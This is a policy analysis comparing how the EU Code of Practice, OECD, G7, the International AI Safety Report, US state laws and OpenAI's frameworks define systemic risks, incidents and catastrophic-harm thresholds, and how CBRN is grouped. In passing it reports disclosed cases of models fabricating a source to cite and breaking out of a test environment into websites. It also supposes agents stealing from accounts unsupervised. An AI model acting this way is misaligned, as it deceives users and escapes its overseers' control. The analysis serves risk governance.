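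After identifying a risk, the company works out how it could arise. The drafters call this "risk modelling" to avoid confusion with threat modelling in cybersecurity, where engineers work out how an attacker might get into a system. The European Commission acknowledges in the Code's glossary that people often use the two terms interchangeably.

The distinction is useful within the Code because one chapter covers both subjects. Its security provisions use "threat" for people and systems that might steal a model. One category is a group roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. If "threat model" also meant the route by which a novice might use a chatbot to make a toxin, a company would have two kinds of threat model for the same product.

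The term "risk modelling" also suits harms without an attacker. In the blackout example, a chain of events leads from a mistake to a city losing power. Some forms of loss of control also involve no attacker. The Code therefore calls for a description of the "pathways" by which a risk could materialise.

### From six risks to four

Drafting the Code took nine months. The Commission's AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs, who worked in four groups and received 427 submissions before the first draft. Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs, also led the *International AI Safety Report*, which uses "systemic risk" in a different sense from the Code.

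The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published on 14 November 2024 according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, listed six systemic risks. Large-scale illegal discrimination and automated AI research were separate items, the latter because it could speed up AI development unpredictably. The drafters still had basic questions, including what criteria make a risk systemic and how to classify AI-generated sexual images of children.

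The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) followed on 19 December and listed five risks. The drafters moved automated research into "loss of human oversight", their new name for loss of control, and clarified that capabilities "are not risks in themselves". They kept discrimination on the list but narrowed it to harm from a model's own tendencies, excluding deliberate misuse.

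By the third draft, in March 2025, only four compulsory risks remained. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* notes that discrimination had moved to the optional list. The same four names appear in the final text and in METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample framework that the evaluation organisation based mainly on the third draft.

| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
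|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory | Part of "loss of human oversight" | No separate entry | Source of risk |
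| Discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory, but narrower | Optional | Example to draw on when looking for further risks |

The definitions of the risks that stayed on the list also changed. In November, cyber offence covered capabilities "such as vulnerability discovery or exploitation", which could include help with small attacks. From December, the attacks had to be large-scale and sophisticated. Manipulation originally included the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge", which could be unintentional, but the final definition requires a *strategic* distortion. The final text broadened the CBRN definition by adding accidents.

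In December the drafters also published the criteria they had used. Some came from the Act's definition. Others concerned the nature of a risk, such as its speed and irreversibility, and closely resemble the features the Frontier Model Forum listed six months later. The rest were practical: whether major international reports already recognised the risk, whether a model's provider could assess it, and whether earlier work had shown that testing for at least part of it was possible.

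The practical criteria probably explain more of the list than the legal ones do, because they favour risks that large developers were already testing for. The final appendix no longer includes the practical criteria, although the drafters still say there that they took international approaches into account.

### Is the list too speculative?

Hugging Face hosts and shares AI models, many of them from small developers, and criticised the first draft from that position in *EU AI Act* (2024). It called CBRN a remote concern and loss of control "a speculative notion without a clear definition or threat model". It argued that manipulation depends too much on context to be measured in a model alone. It considered automated research at most a factor in other risks, which is roughly how the final Code treats it. It found cyber offence and discrimination better grounded, but doubted that testing a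 model outside its setting would show much even about these.

Hugging Face's alternative began with ordinary failures, such as AI-generated code that might cause a worldwide outage like the one that followed a faulty CrowdStrike software update, or commercial models that might expose personal data on an enormous scale. Hugging Face also suspected that the drafters had chosen categories the largest developers would accept because they had already written frameworks about them. This could disadvantage small developers, who can't afford private research on hazards that lack public evidence and shared tests. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights group, similarly objected that the draft favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over current harms to rights.

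Judging by the drafters' practical criteria, the suspicion about where the categories came from was probably justified. The argument about likelihood is weaker. Hugging Face based its view of CBRN on studies of models available in 2024, but a list meant to last has to cover what later models can do. The drafters said they wanted a "future-proof" Code, and they invoked the precautionary principle for risks on which the data are poor. An unlikely risk can also deserve a test if the harm would be large enough. But this reasoning doesn't justify leaving out likely harms, and their omission became the main complaint once discrimination lost its place.

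### The dispute over fundamental rights

In March 2025, politicians who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, objecting that assessing risks to rights and democracy had suddenly become voluntary. They wrote that "this was never the intention" (*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, 2025). CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that Article 3(65) of the Act mentions fundamental rights and recital 110 mentions discrimination and privacy.

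In a joint letter, CDT (2025) and other civil society groups also argued that outside assessors would examine only the risks a company had selected. They said that firms building on a model might get no information about the other risks, and that the Code would be a poor basis for a future technical standard.

One of the drafters' reasons, according to their opponents, was convenience. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) quotes the aim of making compliance "as easy as possible" by using safety frameworks that many companies already had. The letter objects that all but one of those frameworks made no meaningful attempt to address human rights or child sexual abuse material. Existing practice is a sensible guide to how a company can test for a risk, but it can't settle which risks the law requires the company to test for.

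Another reason was that harm to rights arises more clearly in finished systems. A bank that uses a model to judge loan applications decides which data the model sees and who can appeal, so the bank is better placed than the model's provider to check for discrimination. This argument has some force, but it also applies to cyber offence, where much depends on the tools an attacker connects to the model. The Code deals with that problem by having companies consider how others might foreseeably build a model into their software. It could have done the same for discrimination, and the December draft had already allowed for risks that a model's provider could assess but not reduce.

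The drafters' best argument was legal. According to Tech Policy Press, they seemed to think human rights risks were not among the main risks from "high-impact capabilities". Even a crude scoring program can discriminate against women who apply for jobs, so discrimination as such is not specific to frontier AI. Article 3(65) does list harm to rights among the effects of systemic risk, but such harm counts only when the risk is also specific to high-impact capabilities.

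How widely this argument applies depends on what "specific to" means. On a strict reading, a risk qualifies only if less advanced models couldn't cause it, which excludes most discrimination. On a looser reading, a risk also qualifies if people are exposed to it because of a model's advanced capabilities. Hugging Face gives the example of a model that seems good enough at summarising a person's entire history to decide on their unemployment benefit. Governments would not use a weaker model for this, so any resulting discrimination would depend on the advanced capability. In *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, Karathanasis examines ambiguities like this one in the definition and asks whether companies will exploit them.

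The critics got part of what they wanted in the final text. Fundamental rights are one of the five types of risk, and signatories have to draw on examples such as non-discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material when they look for further risks. The drafters also added the ability to cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the list of capabilities, which had not included it in December. So a company has to consider these risks, but it may conclude that none is systemic. If a model's involvement leads to a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, the Code's incident rules still require the signatory to report the breach within 15 days, even if it never tested the model for that risk.

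In September 2026, the Commission's page on the Code showed no change to the list since July 2025. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that is meant to help them apply the Code consistently. When the Code's chairs finished their work, they recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. On that schedule, the first review would be due in summer 2027.

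## Which terms have the OECD and other international bodies defined?

The Frontier Model Forum's domains and the EU's specified risks mostly concern harms that have not happened yet. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, started from events, because it wanted governments to be able to record what goes wrong with AI and learn from each other's records. Experts and policymakers deliberated on the definitions for more than 18 months, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, May 2024) set out the five that resulted.

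An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Four kinds of harm count:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

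The definition of an AI hazard is almost identical, except that the event "could plausibly lead to" one of these harms. The other three terms cover more severe cases.

| Term | Has harm occurred? | How severe is it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI hazard | No, but it plausibly could | Any of the four harms |
| Serious AI hazard | No, but it plausibly could | As for a serious incident or a disaster |
| AI incident | Yes | Any of the four harms |
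| Serious AI incident | Yes | A death, serious harm to health, property, communities or the environment, a serious violation of rights, or "serious and irreversible" disruption of infrastructure |
| AI disaster | Yes | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope |

### Sorting three events

Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends ten times the right dose of a heart drug, and a nurse notices and gives the correct dose. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards, and this one is a serious hazard because the recommended dose could have killed the patient.

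An AI agent that manages a hairdresser's bookings deletes them all, and the business loses a week's income. Financial loss counts as harm to property, so this is an incident, though probably not a serious one.

Elsewhere, the software that balances a region's water supply shuts down the pumps. For nine days 400,000 people have no clean water, several hospital patients die, and the region has to ask for outside help. This is a disaster, and therefore also a serious incident. The classification would be less clear if nobody had died, because engineers got the pumps working again and the disruption was arguably not irreversible. It might still count as serious harm to a community.

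The terms are ordered from potential to actual harm, but a higher-ranked event isn't always more important. The hairdresser's lost bookings rank above the hospital's near miss, though a safety investigator would spend more time on the near miss. The OECD's reporting form, described below, lets people tick more than one level, so a minor injury that could easily have been a death can be both an incident and a serious hazard. Each country may also decide what "serious" means, so two countries with identical events could report different totals.

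### Three meanings of "hazard"

If a chatbot gave a thousand users working instructions for making a nerve agent, a safety engineer would count one hazard, the model itself. The OECD could count up to a thousand, because it could treat each exchange as a hazard or the whole series as one. In content-safety benchmarks, which test whether chatbots give harmful answers, a hazard is a class of output. The AILuminate benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, for instance, has twelve "hazard categories", including hate, defamation and indiscriminate weapons. MLCommons would count a thousand failures in one of these categories.

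The OECD's sense of "hazard" is closer to the engineer's than it first appears. A "circumstance" can be a lasting condition, and Perset and Aranda explain that hazards can include elements of a system's design, training and operating context. On this reading, the model is a hazard before anyone uses it. But almost every capable model could plausibly harm somebody's health, property or rights, so almost all of them would be hazards, and the word would no longer distinguish the dangerous ones.

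"Incident" has no agreed definition either. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses it for events that "did or could have caused harm", which covers the OECD's incidents and many of its hazards. In September 2026, OpenAI promised to disclose incidents of misbehaviour by its models even if they harmed no one, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (2026). In one of the first six cases, a model created a document online so that it could cite it as a source for an answer. The OECD would call this a hazard at most. OpenAI said the industry had no explicit standards for such disclosures, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

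### Serious incidents and near misses in the EU

The EU Code uses the AI Act's term "serious incident", and Perset and Aranda based their definition on a late draft of the Act. The two definitions differ most on rights. The OECD requires a *serious* violation or breach, while the Act covers any infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. If an AI hiring tool unlawfully rejects one applicant because of her age, that could be a serious incident under EU law but an ordinary incident under the OECD definition. But the OECD includes serious harm to communities and serious breaches of intellectual property law, which the Act does not list separately.

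The Code also separates near misses from serious incidents. A company has to consider near misses when it looks for risks, but only serious incidents trigger its duty to report. The OECD has no separate category for near misses, so the nurse's discovery and a confusing dosing screen that nobody has used yet both count as hazards. The EU's distinction is more useful to investigators, because only the nurse's discovery shows how an error got as far as the patient's bedside.

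### What the OECD has built on its definitions

The OECD uses the definitions to sort news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service groups press articles into events and passes on those that mention AI, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards the events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then label each article, and the event takes the majority label. For example, an "incident" is relabelled as a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard. The OECD gives two figures for how many events remain, around 10 a day and an average of 30 a day.

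Tracking incidents through news reports covers the whole world with few resources, but it misses incidents the press doesn't know about. This is a serious gap for frontier AI, because several developers have disclosed incidents only months after they happened. In December 2026, the OECD was still developing a way for people to submit incidents themselves.

Those submissions will follow the form in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), which narrows 88 possible criteria to 29, seven of them compulsory. Suppose a gang uses a model to break into a hospital's network, and surgeons have to postpone operations. The person reporting this can tick physical harm, harm to critical infrastructure, intentional misuse and healthcare, but the form has no box for cyberattacks, CBRN or manipulation. Anyone counting AI-assisted cyberattacks across countries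 would have to search the written descriptions.

The form does include autonomy, with four levels ranging from a system that only supports a person to one that acts with no human in the loop. These levels describe how someone has set the system up, which is an affordance, while developers who list autonomy as a category mean something the model can do.

In February 2026, the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorted news reports into 14 themes, including cyberattacks, synthetic media, child safety and privacy. The themes describe what journalists cover, so a theme's share may fall only because other stories became more popular.

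### The Hiroshima process names the domains

The G7 countries had already named several of the developers' categories. Their voluntary *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, from October 2023, lists risks that developers should consider when they test their systems. The list includes CBRN risks, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also covers disinformation, discrimination, interference with critical infrastructure, and chain reactions that could affect "up to an entire city".

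The OECD then wrote a questionnaire for companies to report how they follow the code, and launched it in February 2025. The first version, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, named none of the capability domains. It included open questions, such as how a company classifies "unreasonable risks", but didn't define that phrase, so two companies could both answer fully without discussing the same risk.

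The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, from May 2026, is more specific than the first version. Companies can tick a box if they have "dangerous capability thresholds" that trigger safeguards. The examples are CBRN, cybersecurity attacks and "dangerous advanced autonomy capabilities", which are the Frontier Model Forum's three domains. Manipulation isn't among the examples, but companies can mention other capabilities.

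A tick shows that a company has thresholds, but not where it sets them. In the next question, the company explains how it decides that a severe risk is "unreasonable", or can describe its general policies if it has no formal thresholds. By the launch in May, more than 50 companies had pledged to report (OECD, 2026). The OECD received 31 reports between June and September 2026 (OECD, *Inside AI risk management*) but has not yet published its full analysis.

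In the early results, 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents, but only eight of those 26 describe assessing the whole system, including the agent's tools, data and connections, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*. The basic term still has no settled definition. In February 2026, the OECD published *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, which compares existing definitions of "agentic AI" and "AI agent".

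| | CBRN | Cyber offence | Autonomy | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code of conduct, 2023 | Named | Named | Only self-replication and training other models | Only disinformation |
| OECD definitions, 2024 | No | No | No | Only mis- and disinformation, as a harm to rights |
| Hiroshima questionnaire, first version, 2025 | No | No | No | Only disinformation, as a research topic |
| OECD incident form, 2025 | No | No | As the degree of human control | No |
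| Hiroshima questionnaire, second version, 2026 | Named | Named | Named | Not among the examples of thresholds |

### Capability without danger

The OECD also has AI Capability Indicators, still in beta, which compare AI systems with human abilities on nine scales, including language, problem solving, creativity and vision. Each scale has five levels. Unlike the incident definitions, the indicators apply even to a system that has never caused or nearly caused harm.

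The OECD's nine capability scales are not designed to show whether an ability is dangerous. A model that reasons well about chemistry might help a pharmacist or a poisoner, and a problem-solving score doesn't measure how much the model would add to what either could already do. The scale called "manipulation" concerns handling physical objects, so it doesn't measure a chatbot's ability to talk pensioners out of their savings.

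### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues cover many of the same risks as the developers' lists but group them by how harm arises. Malicious use covers scams and other criminal uses of AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable performance and loss of control. Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI across society, and the report discusses two: effects on the labour market and risks to human autonomy.

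In the report, "autonomy" means people's ability to make their own choices, whereas developers who worry about autonomy mean a model's ability to act without people. "Systemic risk" is more confusing. EU law ties the term to high-impact capabilities, so all four risks that the EU Code specifies count as systemic, but the report classifies none of them that way.

| Risk | In the EU Code | In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
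|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Specified systemic risk | Malicious use (biological and chemical only) |
| Cyber offence | Specified systemic risk | Malicious use |
| Harmful manipulation | Specified systemic risk | Malicious use |
| Loss of control | Specified systemic risk | Malfunction |
| Job losses | Not specified | Systemic risk |

The report and the Code use "systemic risks" differently, so a minister who hears that "systemic risks need more research" might fund labour economists after reading the report, or virologists after reading the Code. The G7 used the term in 2023 without defining it, and the OECD repeated it in the first Hiroshima questionnaire. In the second questionnaire, the OECD replaced it with risks that could have "broad and potentially cascading socio-economic impacts". The new wording is closer to the report's meaning and avoids a term that already has a legal definition.

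Grouping risks by cause suits a review of evidence, because research on criminals differs from research on faulty software. It works less well for an event whose cause is unusual or unknown. In the most serious of the OpenAI cases that The Standard described, two models broke out of a test environment and into several websites and platforms. This looks like a malfunction because nobody had malicious intentions, but cyberattacks come under malicious use.

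The OECD's terms avoid this problem. An official can record the break-ins as an incident as soon as it is clear they did some harm, even if the cause is still unknown. This is the vocabulary's main strength, and a good reason to use it for reporting even if developers never agree on their categories.

It is much less helpful before anything has happened. Suppose a pre-release test shows that a developer's model can guide novices through making a dangerous virus. The broad reading of "circumstance" would make this a serious AI hazard, but the definition doesn't specify how capable the novices must become, or compared with what. The classification therefore depends on how one interprets "plausibly". *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (December 2026), a guest post for the OECD by Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, points out that we may know a model can help with some cyber tasks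 without being able to estimate how many more attacks will follow.

Records of past events can gradually improve such estimates for common harms like fraud, but they are little use for biological attacks, because the first one recorded might be a disaster. The second Hiroshima questionnaire comes closest to covering this case because it lists the risk domains and mentions capability thresholds, but each company still sets its own thresholds.

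## How large must a harm be to count as catastrophic?

The OECD defines its most serious category, the AI disaster, by whether a community can cope, not by any number. US lawmakers and AI developers have tried to be more exact by setting severity lines, which are amounts of harm, usually in deaths or money, above which a risk counts as catastrophic. These lines vary widely. Fifty-one deaths can be enough under Californian law, while OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts at thousands.

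California legislators lowered the casualty threshold for catastrophic harm while drafting SB 53. An early version required more than 100 people dead or seriously injured, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee. By September 2025 the figure was 50, according to a later Assembly analysis. The alternative threshold of $1 billion in damage did not change.

New York's legislature first passed a bill about "critical harm", which it defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damages. The governor reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The compromise, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adopted California's definition of "catastrophic risk" almost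 word for word. Illinois did the same in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| | Deaths | Money | Other conditions | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | A single incident and one of three kinds of conduct | In force since January 2026; penalties up to $1 million per violation |
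| New York, RAISE Act | As California | As California | As California | From January 2027; up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As California | As California | As California | From January 2027, but frameworks and audits only from 2028 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Plausible, measurable, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable | Voluntary |
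| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property damage or losses | A single incident, but only as an example of severe harm | OpenAI's framework under SB 53, so California can enforce it |
| Frontier Model Forum | "Severe harm to many people" | Tens of billions of dollars | Marginal risk, a credible path, and speed or irreversibility | None |
| UK National Risk Register, 2025 edition | More than 1,000 deaths | Tens of billions of pounds | Either figure is enough | None; a planning tool |

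The UK figures are those the Frontier Model Forum quotes from the 2025 register.

The thresholds also differ in how they weigh deaths against money. California's work out to $20 million per death or serious injury. OpenAI's work out to $100 million if "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion. On that reading, OpenAI's threshold exceeds California's by a much larger factor for financial damage than for deaths and injuries.

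### California's definition, clause by clause

Suppose a man with little training uses a model to make a nerve agent and releases it on a train. To decide whether this is a catastrophic risk under SB 53, a developer must apply the act's definition, which appears in AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The risk must be "foreseeable and material". No probability is specified for either word, so the developer has to judge whether, say, a 1% chance is material. The risk can come from developing, storing, using or deploying the model. Storage matters because the man might have stolen the model's files before anyone released it. The model only has to "materially contribute" to the harm, so it doesn't matter that he bought the chemicals and chose the train himself.

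Fifty-one passengers with permanent lung damage would be enough, even if they all survived. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mentions only "fatalities" when it gives the casualty figure, although it presents the figure as one example of severe harm. Property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count. If the railway company's market value dropped by $5 billion after the attack, none of that would count toward the $1 billion threshold for property damage.

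The harm must arise from "a single incident", which the act doesn't define. It makes more sense to apply this phrase to both deaths and money, as OpenAI does, although it could be read as applying only to money. The list of conduct that follows depends on the same phrase, so on the narrower reading any 51 deaths would qualify, whatever the model had done.

Finally, the incident must involve a model doing at least one of three things:

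- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The train attack fits the first. An AI system that misrouted two trains and killed 60 people would probably fit none of them, even if the crash was easy to foresee.

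Some summaries obscure this requirement. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* and Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* both list the deaths and damage alongside the kinds of conduct, which makes it look as if any one of them would be enough. Both also give the threshold as "50 or more" people, but the act requires more than 50.

The act has three exclusions. The first two cover lawful activity of the federal government and harm that a model caused together with other software without contributing materially. The third sets a baseline by excluding information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, which is a broadly trained, general-purpose model. A recipe in a library book is therefore exempt, but one available only from another company's chatbot is not. This resists risk creep because developers can't excuse a new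 model by pointing to an equally dangerous competitor, though it may not do so for long if people post chatbots' answers on ordinary websites.

The act sets a lower threshold for reporting accidents. Developers must report to the state any loss of control that injures at least one person, and some forms of deception by a model even if nobody is hurt. California allows 15 days for these reports, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

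### Who is supervising the attack?

California's cyberattack clause classifies cases by whether anyone was meaningfully supervising the model, while the EU Code classifies them by the scale and sophistication of the attacks a model enables.

Suppose a gang of five uses a model to find flaws in hospital software and write the code to exploit them, and one member checks and approves every break-in. The EU Code covers this if the attacks are large and sophisticated enough. California's cyberattack clause doesn't, even if the damage reaches $100 billion, because the gang is supervising the model. The clause on evading control might apply if the gang had tricked the model into ignoring its safety training, but "evading" seems to refer to the model's own actions rather than its users'.

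Suppose a company tells an agent to collect unpaid debts, and the agent starts emptying strangers' bank accounts with passwords from an old leak, and nobody notices for a week. California's clause applies if the losses are large enough. The Code's entry on cyber offence may not apply, because using leaked passwords is not very sophisticated, but its entry on loss of control might.

California therefore counts expert help with a weapon but not expert help with hacking. This is surprising because the legislature's findings list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers. OpenAI avoids this gap in its Frontier Governance Framework by following the EU's wording for cyber offence, and it classifies autonomous murder, assault, extortion and theft as loss of control.

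People will also disagree about what counts as "meaningful" oversight. A criminal who gives an agent a goal and reads a summary each evening has some oversight of it, but perhaps not much. In a dispute, the developer would have an interest in showing that the criminal had supervised the agent well.

### An attack that costs $3 billion

Suppose a criminal tells an agent to steal from small businesses and then leaves it alone. Over eight months, the agent breaks into the accounts of 300,000 firms and takes $10,000 from each. The total is $3 billion, and nobody dies.

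| Definition | Does it include the attack? | Deciding word |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Yes, if the whole campaign is one incident; no, if each theft is | "single" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes, if OpenAI considers the harm severe | "including" |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | No | "hundreds" (of billions) |
| Frontier Model Forum | Probably not | "tens" (of billions) |
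| UK National Risk Register, 2025 edition | No | "tens" (of billions) |

Under the state laws, the total loss is large enough and the agent acted without meaningful oversight, but it is unclear whether the thefts were a single incident. They could count as one because the campaign had one operator, one agent and one purpose. However, the agent committed 300,000 thefts in different places over eight months, and each was 100,000 times too small to reach the threshold. If it had instead emptied all the accounts overnight through one faulty software update, almost everyone would call that a single incident, although the victims would have lost the same amount.

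The kind of loss could matter too. Stolen money is clearly a loss of property. But if the agent had instead locked the firms out of their computers and cost them $3 billion in sales, a developer could argue that the lost sales were not property.

The definition in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is open-ended. It covers risks of severe harm, "including" those above $1 billion from a single incident, so OpenAI could choose to count the campaign or leave it out if it were treated as 300,000 separate incidents.

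The Preparedness Framework sets its threshold for severe harm at hundreds of billions of dollars, so $3 billion is at most 1.5% of it. But OpenAI uses that threshold to choose which categories to track, and it already tracks cybersecurity. A model reaches the "High" level in that category if, among other things, it can automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. A model capable of this campaign might well reach that level, even though the campaign would not count as severe harm. So the framework with the highest threshold could still lead to stricter precautions than a law with a much lower one.

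The UK register uses a scale with "catastrophic" as the top level. It rates a cyberattack on water infrastructure as "moderate", with up to 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. The $3 billion campaign would cost more and could be rated higher without being catastrophic. The state laws have no lower levels and define only which risks are catastrophic.

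### Is a number worth having?

A numerical threshold lets people other than the developer apply the definition. An official can count the deaths and add up the losses after an attack. A company can also tell in advance which scenarios its framework has to cover, and an auditor can check whether it left any out. Such checks will matter in Illinois, where large developers will need an independent audit every year from 2028. Because the three laws share a definition, developers also don't have to assess the same model against three different thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as using the same core template.

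The alternative is a definition without a number, such as the one from FEMA, the US emergency management agency, which the Frontier Model Forum also quotes. It defines a catastrophic incident by "extraordinary levels of mass casualties, damage, or disruption". An experienced emergency planner may know what that means, but a company that wants to sell its model could argue that 60 deaths were not extraordinary.

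A numerical threshold also makes it easier to debate what the threshold is for. OpenAI says it set a high one so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with lesser harms. Readers who think thousands of deaths is too high a threshold can dispute that reasoning.

The main argument against a numerical threshold is that nobody knows before a model's release how much harm it will do. The Forum acknowledges that developers' estimates are mostly qualitative and that any figures often come from consulting experts. Even governments misjudge familiar hazards. In 2026, the UK raised its rating for a water supply failure to catastrophic after further analysis showed much worse effects on essential services than expected, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). A developer assessing an unprecedented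 attack can easily put the damage at $900 million instead of $1.1 billion by assuming that the victims recover a little faster.

This is a good reason not to base a release decision on a forecast of deaths or dollars, but it is a weaker objection to using the number to set a law's scope. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their thresholds for capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk. A company can use the number to pick out scenarios that would plainly exceed it, such as a nerve agent on a crowded train, and then test whether its model can help with them, without having to predict how many passengers would die.

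Harm that is slow or spread out is a more serious problem. Ten separate poisonings that each killed 40 people would leave 400 dead without any of them reaching California's threshold. OpenAI's requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable similarly excludes gradual damage that people could still repair. This makes some sense, because a sudden disaster leaves no time to react. The UK also limits its register to acute risks, but it covers slower ones separately in the government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*. None of the three state laws has a second threshold for harm that accumulates.

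California's yearly review is unlikely to fix this by itself, because it isn't required to cover the definition of "catastrophic risk". From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Legislators could deal with much of the problem, without changing any numerical threshold, by borrowing from the OECD's definition of an incident, which includes a "series of events". Similar wording in the state laws would cover the $3 billion campaign. Courts would then have to decide which events belong to the same series, but a developer could no longer exclude a campaign just by counting each theft separately.

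## What does "CBRN" group together, and why do some developers split it?

The laws in California, New York and Illinois all single out expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. That grouping is decades older than these laws. After the Second World War, armies trained for "ABC" warfare (atomic, biological and chemical), and most English-speaking forces later switched to "NBC", with "nuclear" in place of "atomic". Radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, were added last. They became a bigger worry after the Cold War, when planners began to think more about terrorists. By the 2000s "CBRN" was the usual term in NATO forces and in civil protection, where it covers both attacks and accidents, such as a leak at a chemical plant.

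The grouping suits emergency responders, who need detectors, protective suits and a way to decontaminate victims whichever of the four hazards they face. AI developers are concerned with how much a model helps someone make or obtain the weapon, and the four have much less in common in that respect.

The term spread through AI policy in late 2023. The G7 listed CBRN risks in its code of conduct that October, and OpenAI made CBRN one of its four tracked categories in December. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September, based its safety levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which set precautions for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

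### What stands in an attacker's way

In rough terms, the four hazards compare like this:

| Hazard | Main obstacles | Possible scale | How much of the knowledge is classified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Fissile material, specialised equipment, expertise | A city | Much of what a working weapon requires |
| Radiological | Getting enough radioactive material | Usually few deaths, but costly contamination | Little |
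| Chemical | Materials, and making and handling them safely | Depends on the amount released | Little |
| Biological | Laboratory skill and, for new agents, rare expertise | Millions, if the agent spreads between people | Little, because much of it overlaps with medical research |

A language model mainly supplies knowledge, so it matters most where lack of knowledge is the main obstacle. It can't supply the fissile material a nuclear weapon needs. OpenAI accepts that basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but argues that the expertise needed to build a working weapon is extensive and classified, and that the physical barriers would remain even with that expertise. Biology is more worrying because most of the knowledge is public and the difficulty lies in applying it. A novice with the right instructions may still fail for reasons an experienced biologist would recognize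 at once, and a model that can also identify those reasons removes part of the obstacle.

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that information may not be enough for someone who has no laboratory and can't get the materials.

### Who groups what

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) keeps all four hazards in one domain. A model reaches the critical level if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help in reference scenarios to add expected harm "at severe scale". Version 3.1 also introduced a lower level for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm, which might suit radiological weapons and smaller chemical ones. Google doesn't list the scenarios alongside the levels, so a reader can't tell whether any scenario is nuclear.

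OpenAI split the group in April 2025, in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. That version tracks biological and chemical capabilities together, which means that OpenAI tests for them before each major release and prepares safeguards. It puts nuclear and radiological capabilities in a separate "research" category, for risks that don't yet meet all its criteria for tracking. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was on the way, but OpenAI still used the existing levels to rate a new biology model on 30 October, according to *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (Infobae, 2026).

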